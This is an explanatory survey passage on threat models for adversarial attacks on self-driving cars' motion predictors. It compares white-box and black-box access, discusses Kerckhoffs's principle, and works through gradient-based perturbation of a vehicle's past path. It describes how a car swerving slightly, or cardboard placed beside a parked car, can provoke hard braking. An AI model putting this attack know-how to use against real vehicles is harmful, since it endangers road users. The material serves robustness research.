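# Threat models for adversarial attacks on motion prediction: white-box, black-box and worst-case access

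## Motion prediction and what an attacker can know

Motion prediction, often called trajectory prediction, is the task of forecasting where nearby road users will go over the next few seconds from where they have just been. Self-driving cars depend on it. A car about to pass a van, for example, needs to estimate whether the van will stay in its lane. Since 2022, researchers have shown that small, deliberate changes in how another vehicle moves, or in how it appears to a car's sensors, can make the forecast wrong by metres. Such a manipulation is called an adversarial attack. The self-driving car under attack is the victim vehicle, and the vehicle that someone steers or disguises to mislead it is the adversarial vehicle.

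Studies of these attacks differ in what they assume the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the prediction model's design and learned parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the parameters and works from the model's outputs or a substitute model. Whether this difference matters much for road safety depends on the predictor's inputs and what else the attacker has to find out.

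### From sensors to a plan

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual chain of perception, prediction and planning. In perception, a LiDAR sensor measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. A detector turns the cloud into boxes, each with a position, dimensions, a heading and a confidence score, and a tracker links the boxes over time to give every road user a recent path. Prediction turns those paths into future positions. Planning combines the forecasts with everyone's current position to choose the car's own path. A mistake in perception can therefore affect how the car brakes.

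Most of the experiments use nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city traffic. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) follows the recommendation of the dataset's makers. For each vehicle, the predictor takes in 4 past positions, half a second apart, and outputs 12 future positions at the same spacing, reaching six seconds ahead. Each position is a pair of coordinates on the ground, so the predictor takes in 8 numbers and outputs 24. Some models also take in headings, the paths of neighbouring vehicles or a map of the lanes. For NGSIM, a set of highway recordings, the same paper uses 15 past and 25 future positions at 5 per second.

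Drivers' intentions are uncertain, so many models predict several possible futures for one vehicle. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) treats these as equally likely samples and averages the error over all of them. Zhang and colleagues keep only the path with the highest predicted probability.

### Measuring a wrong forecast

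Two measures of error recur throughout this research. Write $p_i$ for the predicted position at future step $i$, $s_i$ for the true position, and $T$ for the number of steps (12 on nuScenes). The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are

$$\mathrm{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\lVert p_i - s_i\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{FDE} = \lVert p_T - s_T\rVert .$$

ADE and FDE are distances in metres, and neither is close to zero even in ordinary traffic. Trajectron++, a model that many of these studies attack, had an ADE of 2.69 m and an FDE of 5.39 m on nuScenes when Zhang and colleagues ran it with a map and no attack.

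Direction matters as well as distance. A forecast that is two metres too far along the road has the other car arriving a little early, whereas two metres sideways can put it in the wrong lane. Zhang and colleagues therefore also project the error onto a chosen direction,

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(p_i - s_i)\cdot r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is an arrow of length one that points left, right, forwards or backwards relative to the vehicle's travel. Lanes in their datasets are about 3.7 m wide, and they take half of that, about 1.85 m, as the deviation above which an attack is likely to have real consequences. Once the average sideways error passes half a lane, the last predicted position probably lies in a different lane, and a planner that expects a car to cut in will slow down or stop. The figure is a rule of thumb drawn from case studies. In one of those cases an average leftward error of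 only 1.27 m already produced a forecast that crossed the victim's path, and by the planning logic of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the victim would have braked hard.

A large prediction error can also be harmless. When Lou and colleagues placed objects at random around a parked car, their test vehicle predicted that the car would start moving, but in a direction that posed no threat. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) likewise warn in *AdvDO* that a large average displacement error (ADE) does not necessarily lead to a collision. Schumann and colleagues point out that ADE can also penalise correct forecasts, because most studies alter a vehicle's past path but compare the new forecast with the future in the original recording. If the recorded car turned left at a junction, but its altered approach makes that turn impossible, ADE still counts a correct forecast of no left turn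 as an error.

### Two routes of attack

More commonly, the attacker drives a chosen path. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker drives alongside the victim and deviates slightly from a normal path, so that the predictor forecasts a lane change while the attacker's car goes straight on. The victim brakes to give way, and on a motorway the vehicle behind may hit it. The researchers cap the deviation at 1 m for each recorded position, which keeps the attacker's car in its lane, because a car about 1.7 m wide in the centre of a 3.7 m lane has 1 m to spare on either side. They also limit the car's speed, acceleration and rate of change of acceleration, so that a real car could follow the path. Such a limit on how far the attacker may change the input is called a perturbation budget.

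The other route leaves the adversarial vehicle parked. Lou and colleagues place pieces of cardboard around a car at the roadside. The extra laser reflections shift and rotate the box that the victim's detector draws around the car, the tracker treats the shifts as movement, and the predictor forecasts that the parked car is pulling out. This attack doesn't require anyone to drive a precise path, but the attacker loses direct control over the predictor's input and can cause only the shifts that some arrangement of objects produces.

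### Goal, knowledge and capability

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For a driven path, the goal might be to raise the ADE, to fake a lane change or to hide a real one. The capabilities are the 1 m budget and the car's physical limits. Knowledge is harder to specify because it comes in several degrees and kinds.

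The degrees describe how much access an attacker has to the model. The table follows a division that Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) made for machine learning in general in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, and adds a row for attackers with even less access. A query is one run of the target model on an input the attacker chooses.

| What the attacker has | Usual name | How the attacker finds a harmful input |
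|---|---|---|
| Full parameters | White-box or gradient-based | Computes directly how each input number affects the error |
| Numerical outputs: predicted positions for any query | Black-box, score-based | Changes the input a little, compares the outputs, repeats |
| Yes/no outputs: whether a query achieved the goal | Black-box, decision-based | Starts from a large change that works and shrinks it while the answer stays yes |
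| A substitute model only, trained on the target's training data or similar data | Black-box, transfer attack | Computes the attack on the substitute and uses it on the target |
| Nothing: no parameters, no queries, no training data | No-box | Builds a substitute from whatever small amount of data is to hand |

The yes/no row needs care in motion prediction, because a predictor outputs positions rather than a yes or no. *DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) constructs a yes/no answer, which is yes when, for example, the sideways error exceeds 2 m. Its search algorithm uses only that answer, but computing it takes both the predicted path and the true future path, so someone must still have access to the numerical outputs. An attacker on the road would instead need an observable sign, such as the victim's braking.

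Even attackers said to know nothing about a model usually know a little. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020), the attacker cannot query the model or do large-scale training but has a limited amount of data. In *Adversarial Example Games* (2020), the attacker knows the general type of model. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, point out that even a so-called zero-knowledge attacker knows what task the system performs and roughly what data it was trained on. Anyone who attacks a motion predictor knows that it takes recent positions as input, and can download thousands of recorded examples.

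The terms for attacker knowledge are used less consistently than the table suggests. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and a black-box attacker as one with minimal knowledge and perhaps query access. Grey-box covers everything in between, such as knowing the model's design but not its parameters. By this definition, an attacker who has every parameter but not the training data is grey-box, while papers on motion prediction call the same attacker white-box. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a review of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, instead records separately whether the attacker can make queries, how detailed the answers are, and the amount and quality of data the attacker starts with. One of its examples is a model that runs in an encrypted enclave on the attacker's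 own hardware, where the attacker can make unlimited queries but can't see the parameters. Someone who bought the same car as the victim might have similar access.

### Why parameters give a gradient

What sets the top row of the table apart is the gradient. Suppose the attacker wants a large ADE. Moving the adversarial vehicle's latest position 10 cm to the left might raise the ADE by 30 cm; the same shift in its oldest position might raise it by 2 cm. (The figures are invented.) The gradient is the full list of such sensitivities, one for each input number, and it shows which way to move every position at once. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, write the idea as a straight-line approximation. If $L(x)$ is the error on input $x$, then for a nearby input $x'$

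$$L(x') \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)\cdot(x'-x),$$

where $\nabla L(x)$ is the gradient. The approximation fails further away, so the attacker takes a small step, computes a new gradient and steps again; projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard method, adds a return to the allowed range after each step.

A neural network is a chain of simple operations, mostly additions and multiplications by parameters. An attacker who knows the parameters can find the slope of every operation and use the chain rule to combine the slopes into the gradient, in a single pass from the output back to the input. Ordinary software already does this because training requires it. Without the parameters, an attacker who receives numerical outputs can still estimate the gradient by shifting each input number in turn, rerunning the model and noting how the output changes. For one vehicle on nuScenes, this takes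 nine queries, one for the original path and one for each of its eight numbers. An image classifier may have more than a hundred thousand input numbers, and each would need its own query. Numerical outputs should therefore be far more useful to an attacker in motion prediction than in image research, where the vocabulary comes from.

Even with a model's full parameters, an attacker may not be able to compute a gradient. Zhang and colleagues note that some predictors may contain steps with no usable gradient, and Lou and colleagues encounter the same problem between the modules of a driving system. Their attacker knows every model in the chain but still cannot differentiate the forecast with respect to the position of a piece of cardboard.

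### Four kinds of knowledge

Besides access to the model, an attacker may or may not have the past paths of the other vehicles in the scene, their future paths, and the victim's live sensor data. Cao and colleagues' white-box threat model gives the attacker the model's parameters and the past and future paths of all road users. *SA-Attack* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) does the same. But an attacker could not learn from a leaked copy of the model where a third car will be in three seconds.

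The other cars' future paths matter because an attacker has to plan a path before driving it. By the time the victim makes its forecast, those cars will have moved, and their new positions are part of the predictor's input. Zhang and colleagues tested how well an attack works without knowing these paths. In 75 scenes from Apolloscape, another set of city recordings, their attacker knew the first three seconds of traffic, forecast the next three with a prediction model called GRIP++, and planned the attack from that forecast. The resulting prediction errors were 95% as large as when the attacker knew the true future paths. They attribute this to the adversarial vehicle's own path, which they say has the most influence on the forecast for that vehicle. The test covers only one model and one dataset, and the attacker forecast the traffic with the same model it was attacking, but the result suggests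 that experimenters assume perfect foresight more for convenience than because the attack needs it.

Experiments on recorded traffic usually change the predictor's inputs directly, as if the attacker could read the victim's tracker. A real attacker has to measure the scene from another vehicle or in advance. Lou and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the victim's models in full but cannot access the sensor data it collects during the attack. Their attacker gathers substitute data by driving a LiDAR-equipped car past the same spot. This substitution initially limited the attack, because object positions worked out for one approach speed no longer posed a threat when the victim approached faster. Lou and colleagues had to redesign the attack to work over a range of speeds.

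Some recent work on related problems distinguishes between the different things an attacker might know. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), on cars that share sensor data, lists the victim's unknown prediction model and the unknown future of the scene as separate difficulties. *Beyond Crash* (2026), on misleading a camera-based driving system with a screen on the car in front, has a threat-model table with separate columns for the model's parameters, its real-time outputs and the victim's planned route.

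### The worst case

"Worst case" has two meanings in this literature. It may mean the most harmful input, or it may mean the best-informed attacker. Carlini and colleagues give a formula for the former, the expected maximum loss within a budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right].$$

In motion prediction, $x$ is the recorded past of a scene, $y$ the true future, $f$ the predictor and $L$ a loss such as ADE. $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far the altered past $x'$ departs from the original, for instance by the largest shift of any position, and $\epsilon$ is the budget, for instance 1 m. The measure uses the most harmful input within the budget for each scene and averages the loss over scenes. A related measure is the smallest change that does a given amount of harm, which Li and colleagues search for.

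The maximum in the formula depends on the model, the scenes and the budget, not on what the attacker knows. Knowledge affects only whether somebody finds the harmful input. A driver who found it by luck would do as much damage as one who computed it from stolen parameters.

Papers often conflate the two meanings. Cao and colleagues, and later Yin and colleagues, justify their generous assumptions by saying that they want to explore what a powerful adversary can do. They also cite Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable key. NIST gives testing systems against "worst-case adversaries" as the main reason for white-box analysis. Carlini and colleagues distinguish two purposes. One is to stop a real attacker, in which case it matters what that attacker could plausibly learn. The other is to find out how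 badly a system can fail. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search may find it. For the second purpose, it does not matter how an outsider would get the parameters, because the testers are searching their own model.

Computing the exact maximum loss within the attack budget is usually intractable, so researchers run the strongest attack they have and report the loss it reaches. This loss is a lower bound on the maximum, because a better search might find a more harmful input. Biggio and Roli write that attacks with perfect knowledge provide "empirical upper bounds" on the damage, meaning the damage that attackers who know less can do. That bound holds only if the better-informed attacker also searches at least as well. A gradient method that gets stuck can do less harm than a thorough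 black-box search on the same model.

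## The argument from Kerckhoffs's principle and the objections to it

Cao et al. and Yin et al. each justify white-box access in a single sentence by appealing to Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century military cryptography, rather than by arguing that anyone on the road will have a predictor's parameters. Neither explains how a rule about ciphers applies to a model that forecasts traffic. Part of the rule applies well, but the best argument for white-box testing needs very little from cryptography.

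### A rule for military ciphers

Kerckhoffs's principle comes from *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article by the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. He listed six requirements for a cipher that many army commanders would share indefinitely. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without harm. Another is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like. The other four are that the cipher must be unbreakable in practice, suit the telegraph, need only one operator and be easy to use.

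Kerckhoffs used "secret" to mean the material part of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines, and not the key. He reasoned that an army has to give this material to many people, and that any battle one of them fights in could expose it, however loyal they are. He mentions a Spaniard who stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake two towns. Kerckhoffs condemned the code dictionary that the French army then used, and urged the war ministry to accept only a method that its schools could teach openly and its neighbours could copy.

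Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gave Kerckhoffs's principle a mathematical form. It defines a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations, one for each key, together with the probability of choosing each key. Shannon assumes that the enemy knows the whole family and all the probabilities, but not which key was chosen. This assumption, that "the enemy knows the system", is now called Shannon's maxim. A system with only one possible key therefore has no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse its one transformation. Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system, and replied that a codebreaker's doubt about the type of cipher can count as doubt about part of the key. He also called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because users must expect the enemy to find out the system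 eventually.

Petitcolas (2023) draws the general lesson in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* that every secret is a possible point of failure, so a security system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget the part about replacing the key.

### From ciphers to motion predictors

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, made an early use of the principle in machine learning that was more careful than many later ones. They studied software that flags unusual network traffic, and took the principle to mean that the attacker knows which learning algorithm is running and how it works. They wrote that the trained model or its training data may be harder to get. They still assumed that the attacker has the trained model, because in their application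 someone who can listen to the same network can collect almost the same data and train almost the same model.

Carlini and colleagues cite the principle to support a broader assumption, that the attacker knows everything about how a defence works. They build their advice around white-box tests, in which that knowledge includes the parameters. In a position paper on language models, *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) call white-box testing the most common kind of evaluation in earlier robustness research. They note that it fits Kerckhoffs's principle, but the main reason they give for using it is that it allows the strongest attacks and so measures robustness most accurately. It also became practical because researchers published their models.

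In motion prediction, Cao and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle "to better motivate defense methods", and Yin and colleagues write that, according to the principle, white-box attacks can motivate more effective defences. Both give the attacker the model's parameters and the future positions of every road user. Kerckhoffs had told designers not to rely on hiding their apparatus. Kloft and Laskov argued separately for extending this advice to trained parameters, but neither threat model includes a separate argument for that extension or for extending the advice to future positions.

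### Why resistance to white-box attacks covers black-box ones

The argument that supports white-box testing best is about what different attackers can do, and it would hold if Kerckhoffs had never written.

1. Fix a predictor, a set of scenes, a goal such as raising the ADE, and a perturbation budget.
2. An attacker who has the parameters can do anything that a black-box attacker can do. Someone with a copy of the model can answer any query by running it, or can ignore the parameters and train a substitute.
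3. The best white-box attack therefore does at least as much harm as the best black-box attack.
4. If no white-box attack pushes the error past some limit, no black-box attack does either.

Write $B$ for the inputs that a black-box attacker is able to find, $W$ for those that a white-box attacker is able to find, and $X$ for all inputs within the budget. Then $B \subseteq W \subseteq X$, and for a loss $L$

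$$\max_{x'\in B} L(x') \;\le\; \max_{x'\in W} L(x') \;\le\; \max_{x'\in X} L(x').$$

A failed black-box attack does not show that a model is robust. The attacker may have run out of queries or trained a poor substitute model, while harmful inputs that another attacker could find remain within the perturbation budget.

The argument only works if the attackers being compared have the same budget. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) attacked the best defence then known for MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Despite many attempts, nobody had broken it with changes of at most 0.3 to each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer and colleagues changed only background pixels, but by any amount, and the defended model failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked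 well, with a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model. Similarly, a motion predictor that resists every path within 1 m of a normal one may still fail when a car swerves by 2 m, or when someone puts cardboard beside a parked car, as Lou and colleagues did.

The argument also requires that one attacker's knowledge contain the other's, so it doesn't rank attackers who each know something the other doesn't. For example, a thief with a leaked copy of the predictor knows its parameters, while a driver who has followed the same model of car for a week and watched when it brakes knows something about its detector, tracker and planner, which aren't in the leaked copy.

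Finally, a white-box attack measures the worst case only if it finds the maximum, and the particular algorithm a tester runs may miss it. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a model looks more robust against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The stronger attacker can always do what the weaker one does, so this result means the test was incomplete, perhaps because a gradient search got stuck. Carlini and colleagues recommend also running gradient-free attacks and comparing the results case by case. If a gradient-free attack often succeeds where the gradient-based one fails, they suspect gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients less useful for finding harmful inputs without removing those inputs.

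Schwinn and colleagues express the gap as a pair of bounds. If $\delta^*$ is the largest change in the output that any permitted input can cause, an attack gives a lower bound and a certificate, meaning a mathematical proof about all permitted inputs, gives an upper one:

$$\delta_{\text{attack}} \le \delta^* \le \delta_{\text{certificate}} .$$

Suppose, for illustration, that PGD, the standard gradient method, shifts a forecast by 5 m and a certificate rules out any shift above 8 m. A black-box search could still find a 6 m shift, which would show that PGD had missed a stronger attack. Only the certificate lets the designer state a limit for every black-box attacker. A failed white-box attack is evidence for such a limit, and the evidence is stronger the harder the testers tried.

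### Worst cases without an attacker

Worst-case testing is also useful when there is no attacker, because random tests rarely expose rare failures. Testers would need about three billion random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing the one-in-a-billion failure in Carlini and colleagues' example. A deliberate search can be far more efficient. Gilmer and colleagues cite their own earlier result on an artificial high-dimensional dataset, where an adversary could reliably find errors in a model that was wrong on fewer than one in 100 million random samples.

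When a thorough search finds no failure, the developer has strong evidence that ordinary traffic won't cause one by chance either, as long as the inputs stay within the budget. A failure that the search does find is harder to interpret, because the search doesn't measure how often drivers would produce that input by accident. They may almost never do so if the harmful path has to follow a calculated line to within a few centimetres. Motion predictors also make large errors in ordinary traffic, so a developer with limited time has to choose between fixing common mistakes and fixing rare extreme ones, and the maximum loss alone is a poor guide to that choice.

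### A predictor has no key

Kerckhoffs could let the enemy know the system because the correspondents kept the key secret. A motion predictor normally has no key, so for an attacker who knows everything about it, it is, in Shannon's terms, a system with a single transformation. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, make this argument about image classifiers. They hold that no algorithm is secure without some secret that the attacker lacks, and that defences against white-box attacks will therefore seldom be of practical use.

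That is true of encryption, where the intended reader must be able to do something that the enemy cannot. A predictor doesn't have to keep anything from anyone. It has to stay roughly right when its input shifts a little, and a published formula can have that property. Take a predictor that extends a car's average velocity in a straight line. On nuScenes, where it would receive the positions $x_{-3}$ to $x_0$, its forecast for the last of the 12 steps would be

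$$p_{12} = x_0 + 12\cdot\frac{x_0-x_{-3}}{3} = 5x_0 - 4x_{-3}.$$

An attacker who can shift each position by 1 m can move this forecast by at most $5+4=9$ m. If the predictor took the velocity from the last two positions only, the forecast would be $13x_0-12x_{-1}$ and the limit would be 25 m. Averaging over a longer stretch makes the forecast more stable, but the predictor then reacts more slowly when a car brakes. Nine metres is still a poor guarantee (limits on speed and acceleration would tighten it), but it holds against every such attacker, including one who knows the formula.

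Someone might object that a neural network's parameters are its key, but parameters do badly on both of the tests that Carlini and colleagues give for the small amount of information a defence may keep secret. The defender must be able to replace the secret easily if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. Replacing parameters means training and checking a new model, and the old attack may still work, because harmful inputs often transfer between models, even those with different designs and training data. Each numerical forecast also reveals some information about the parameters. An attacker who receives such forecasts may not need the parameters anyway, since nine queries are enough to estimate the gradient for one vehicle's eight input numbers.

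Taran and colleagues built a classifier with a secret key, which determines how the pixels of each image are shuffled before the network receives the image. The attacker in their study knows the design and the training data and can see the label the system gives to any image, but doesn't know the shuffle. They tested the classifier on MNIST and a similar set of clothing pictures, and reported that even this simple transformation was a reasonable defence against gradient-based attacks. They suggest that every self-driving car could have its own key and classifier, but concede that this would make training more complex. They also assume that the attacker can't see inside the system, for instance because it runs on a protected chip. An attacker who saw the shuffled image could easily work out the key.

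Later work on images kept the idea of a secret key. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) reports that a keyed defence withstood attackers who guessed a key or computed their attack over 30 different keys. *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key and Its Applications* (2022) describes the protection as conditional on the key staying secret.

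| Candidate secret | Can the defender replace it easily? | Is it safe from an attacker who makes queries? |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's parameters | No, a new model needs training and checking | No, each forecast depends on them |
| A fixed offset added to every output | Yes | No, the attacker subtracts the expected output from the observed one |
| A secret shuffle of the inputs | Only by also retraining the network behind it | Perhaps, if the attacker sees only labels and nothing inside the system |
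| Random numbers drawn afresh for each forecast | Yes, every forecast replaces them | Yes, old values don't reveal the next ones |

The shuffle would probably protect a motion predictor much less than an image classifier. The images Taran and colleagues used have 784 pixels, and the number of possible orderings has more than 1,900 digits. The predictor's eight input numbers have only 40,320 orderings, few enough for a computer to try them all. An attacker who receives numerical forecasts wouldn't need to find the right ordering, because the same nine queries give the gradient of the whole system, including the shuffle. Adding a map and neighbouring vehicles to the input would allow a longer key, but the attacker would still need to test only the eight numbers that the adversarial vehicle controls.

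### Other drivers' futures are not part of the system

Shannon assumed an enemy who knows how likely each message is, but not which message was sent. Other drivers' future paths resemble the message more than the system, and unlike a message, they can't be stolen, because the drivers haven't chosen them yet. If the analogy holds, applying the principle means assuming that the attacker has good statistics about traffic and can make whatever forecasts those statistics allow. Zhang and colleagues tested such an attacker and found that forecasting the other cars' paths, instead of knowing them, reduced the attack's effect by only about 5%. Cao and colleagues and Yin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the actual future paths, which Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't cover.

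One defence of this generosity is the inclusion argument that extra knowledge can't weaken the best attack, so a predictor that withstands an attacker with perfect foresight will also withstand one who has to guess. But this reasoning applies to predictors that withstand the attack, and both papers report attacks that succeed. The success of an attacker who knows the future doesn't show that an ordinary driver would succeed, so assuming foresight is cautious when testing a defence but can overstate the threat when demonstrating an attack.

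The same is true of the parameters. A successful white-box attack proves that harmful inputs exist within the budget, which is a fair reason to want a defence. Cao and colleagues use the principle only for this purpose, to motivate defences. Treating the resulting error as an estimate of what would happen on the road is a much stronger claim.

### A rule for designers

Kerckhoffs was advising a ministry on what to buy, and his principle is about which secrets a designer should not depend on. A company can follow it and still keep its model in an encrypted chip. Engineers can use a white-box test to learn how their car would fare if the parameters leaked, but not how likely a leak is.

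Shannon's phrase "in the long run realistic" is a forecast, however, and Kerckhoffs's worry about the number of people who hold the material applies to a predictor that a manufacturer installs in every car it sells. But a manufacturer can make a stolen model out of date by sending out a new one. Kerckhoffs considered a similar idea from some of his contemporaries, who thought that a field cipher needed to hold for only three or four hours, because orders soon lose their importance, and that an army could always change the key. He answered that some messages matter for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that once the enemy has broken one message, it can immediately read every later one in the same key. He wrote that the freedom to change keys was essential, but that an army would be wrong to count on it during a long campaign.

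For a predictor, the corresponding danger is that an attack computed on last year's model still works on this year's. The danger depends on how much the update changes the model's mistakes, so someone would have to measure how much frequent updates reduce the value of stolen parameters.

Gilmer and colleagues also ask who moves first. If attackers must settle on a method before the designer trains the model, the designer has a large advantage, because he or she can collect examples of the attack and train on them. White-box testing assumes that the designer moves first and the attacker then studies the result. Shannon compared his assumption to game theory, where the opponent finds out one's strategy. In practice, manufacturers and attackers would both move many times. White-box testing covers the period after each release, when the model is fixed and the attacker has time to work on it.

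### Cheaper attacks and missing motives

A sensible attacker picks the easiest method that works, and Gilmer and colleagues doubt that this is often a subtle change to a model's input. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could use the stickers that researchers designed to make image classifiers misread signs, but could also knock the sign over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. They looked for a real product whose attackers would need a change that no human could notice, and found no convincing case. They argue that if an attacker has an easier route that doesn't involve fooling the model, research on fooling the model may be missing something important about the system's security.

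An attacker can easily make a self-driving car brake hard by pulling in front of it and braking. Zhang and colleagues' attacker gets a similar result with a small calculated deviation, which is easier to deny because the attacker's car never leaves its lane and a video would show the victim braking for no visible reason. Gilmer and colleagues agree that deniability is useful to attackers but don't regard it as a firm requirement. Deniability seems a weak reason to steal a model, though it might be enough reason for someone who already had one to use this attack.

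Their easiest attack, which they call the test set attack, needs no change to the input. The attacker presents ordinary inputs and waits for the model to get one wrong. On the road, this would mean driving normally in places where forecasts tend to be poor. Every predictor that makes errors on ordinary inputs is vulnerable to this attack, and a defence that makes ordinary forecasts worse helps the attacker.

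Carlini and colleagues concede that small, bounded changes don't match real threats well, but argue that a model which fails against such changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This is plausible for images, because a real attacker usually has more freedom than the budget allows. Failure within the budget is weaker evidence about real attackers in motion prediction, because a real driver can deviate by more than 1 m but can't know the other cars' future paths or follow a calculated line exactly.

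Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, takes a different view in the same paper. He argues that in security, the overall number of errors matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, since an attacker can use a single reliable error again and again. He considers it too optimistic to assume that attackers are never present and too pessimistic to assume they always are. The paper reproduces a comparison of image classifiers in which one defence was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

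The same calculation is easy to set up for a predictor. Suppose a defence adds $a$ metres to the average error in normal traffic and removes $b$ metres under attack, and that a metre of error does $w$ times as much damage under attack as in normal traffic. If a fraction $p$ of forecasts are under attack, the defence pays off when

$$w\,p\,b > (1-p)\,a .$$

With invented values of $a=0.2$ and $b=2$, and equal damage ($w=1$), the defence is justified only if attackers are present for more than 9% of forecasts. If errors under attack are 100 times as damaging, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, which is still nearly four seconds of attack per hour of driving for every car in the fleet. Few people would expect attacks to be that common, so the threat of attack alone would be a weak reason to adopt a defence that loses this much ordinary accuracy. Carlini and colleagues likewise accept that any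 loss of ordinary accuracy may be too much when attacks are very unlikely and the resulting errors do little damage.

They also doubt that many people would want to attack. In a footnote to the example of a self-driving car that misreads road signs, they say that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm such cars. The footnote cites no evidence, and money is not the only motive for causing a crash, but Kerckhoffs's principle does not contradict the claim. A shortage of attackers weakens the security case for white-box tests of motion predictors but does not affect their use in finding rare failures.

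## Experiments that use the model's gradients

Many researchers who attack motion predictors assume access to the model's parameters, as Yan and Yin noted in 2025, and nearly all of them use some version of projected gradient descent (PGD). Their experiments show that small changes in a past path can cause large errors in a forecast. The size of the errors varies widely with the model, the dataset and the movements the researchers allow the adversarial vehicle.

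### How PGD alters a past path

The attacker starts from the adversarial vehicle's recorded past path $x$ and looks for a perturbation $\delta$, which consists of one small shift for each position. In each round, the attacker moves $\delta$ along the gradient of the error $L$ with step size $\alpha$, then returns to the nearest perturbation in the allowed set $C$:

$$\hat\delta = \delta + \alpha\,\nabla L(x+\delta), \qquad \delta_{\text{new}} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{v\in C}\lVert v-\hat\delta\rVert .$$

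Zhang and colleagues use a variant of this procedure:

1. Draw a small random shift for every past position.
2. If the shifts break a limit on distance, speed or acceleration, shrink them until they don't.
3. Add the shifts to the recorded path, run the predictor and measure the error against the recorded future.
4. Compute the gradient of that error and move every position a little in the direction that increases it.
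5. Go back to step 2, up to 100 times, and keep the shifts that caused the largest error.

A toy predictor makes the arithmetic easy to follow. It takes a car's last two positions, half a second apart, and assumes that the car will keep the same velocity for the next 3 seconds, or six steps. Its final forecast is

$$p_6 = x_0 + 6(x_0 - x_{-1}) = 7x_0 - 6x_{-1}.$$

Shifting the latest position 1 cm to the left moves this forecast 7 cm to the left, and shifting the previous position 1 cm to the left moves it 6 cm to the right. The gradient of the leftward error is therefore $(7,-6)$. Suppose that the car is driving straight ahead and the attacker may shift each position by up to 0.2 m. With a step size of 0.01 and a starting shift of 1 cm, PGD proceeds like this (leftward shifts are positive):

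| Round | Previous position | Latest position | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 m | 0.01 m | 0.07 m |
| 1 | −0.06 m | 0.08 m | 0.92 m |
| 2 | −0.12 m | 0.15 m | 1.77 m |
| 3 | −0.18 m | 0.20 m (cut from 0.22) | 2.48 m |
| 4 | −0.20 m (cut from −0.24) | 0.20 m (cut from 0.27) | 2.60 m |

The final error is 13 times the budget. This is the true maximum because the toy predictor is linear. A neural network's gradient changes from one path to the next, so PGD can stop at a path that is more harmful than its neighbours but not the most harmful overall.

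To cause the 2.6 m error, the car has to swerve right and then left within a second. If its earlier positions stay unchanged, this takes a sideways acceleration of about $(0.2+2\times0.2)/0.5^2 = 2.4$ m/s². Zhang and colleagues allow only 0.94 m/s² on nuScenes. Under that limit, the largest error in the toy case falls to 1.5 m, or to 2.1 m if the attacker also shifts earlier positions to prepare for the swerve.

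The acceleration limit matters more when the budget is 1 m. Two unrestricted shifts of 1 m would move the forecast by 13 m, but they would require an acceleration of 12 m/s², and Cao and colleagues say a top sports car can reach only about 10 m/s². Under the 0.94 m/s² limit, an attacker who shifts only the last two positions can cause an error of at most 3.5 m. The attacker does this by actually starting to drift left, which a human driver might also take for a lane change.

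### The first results, from 2022

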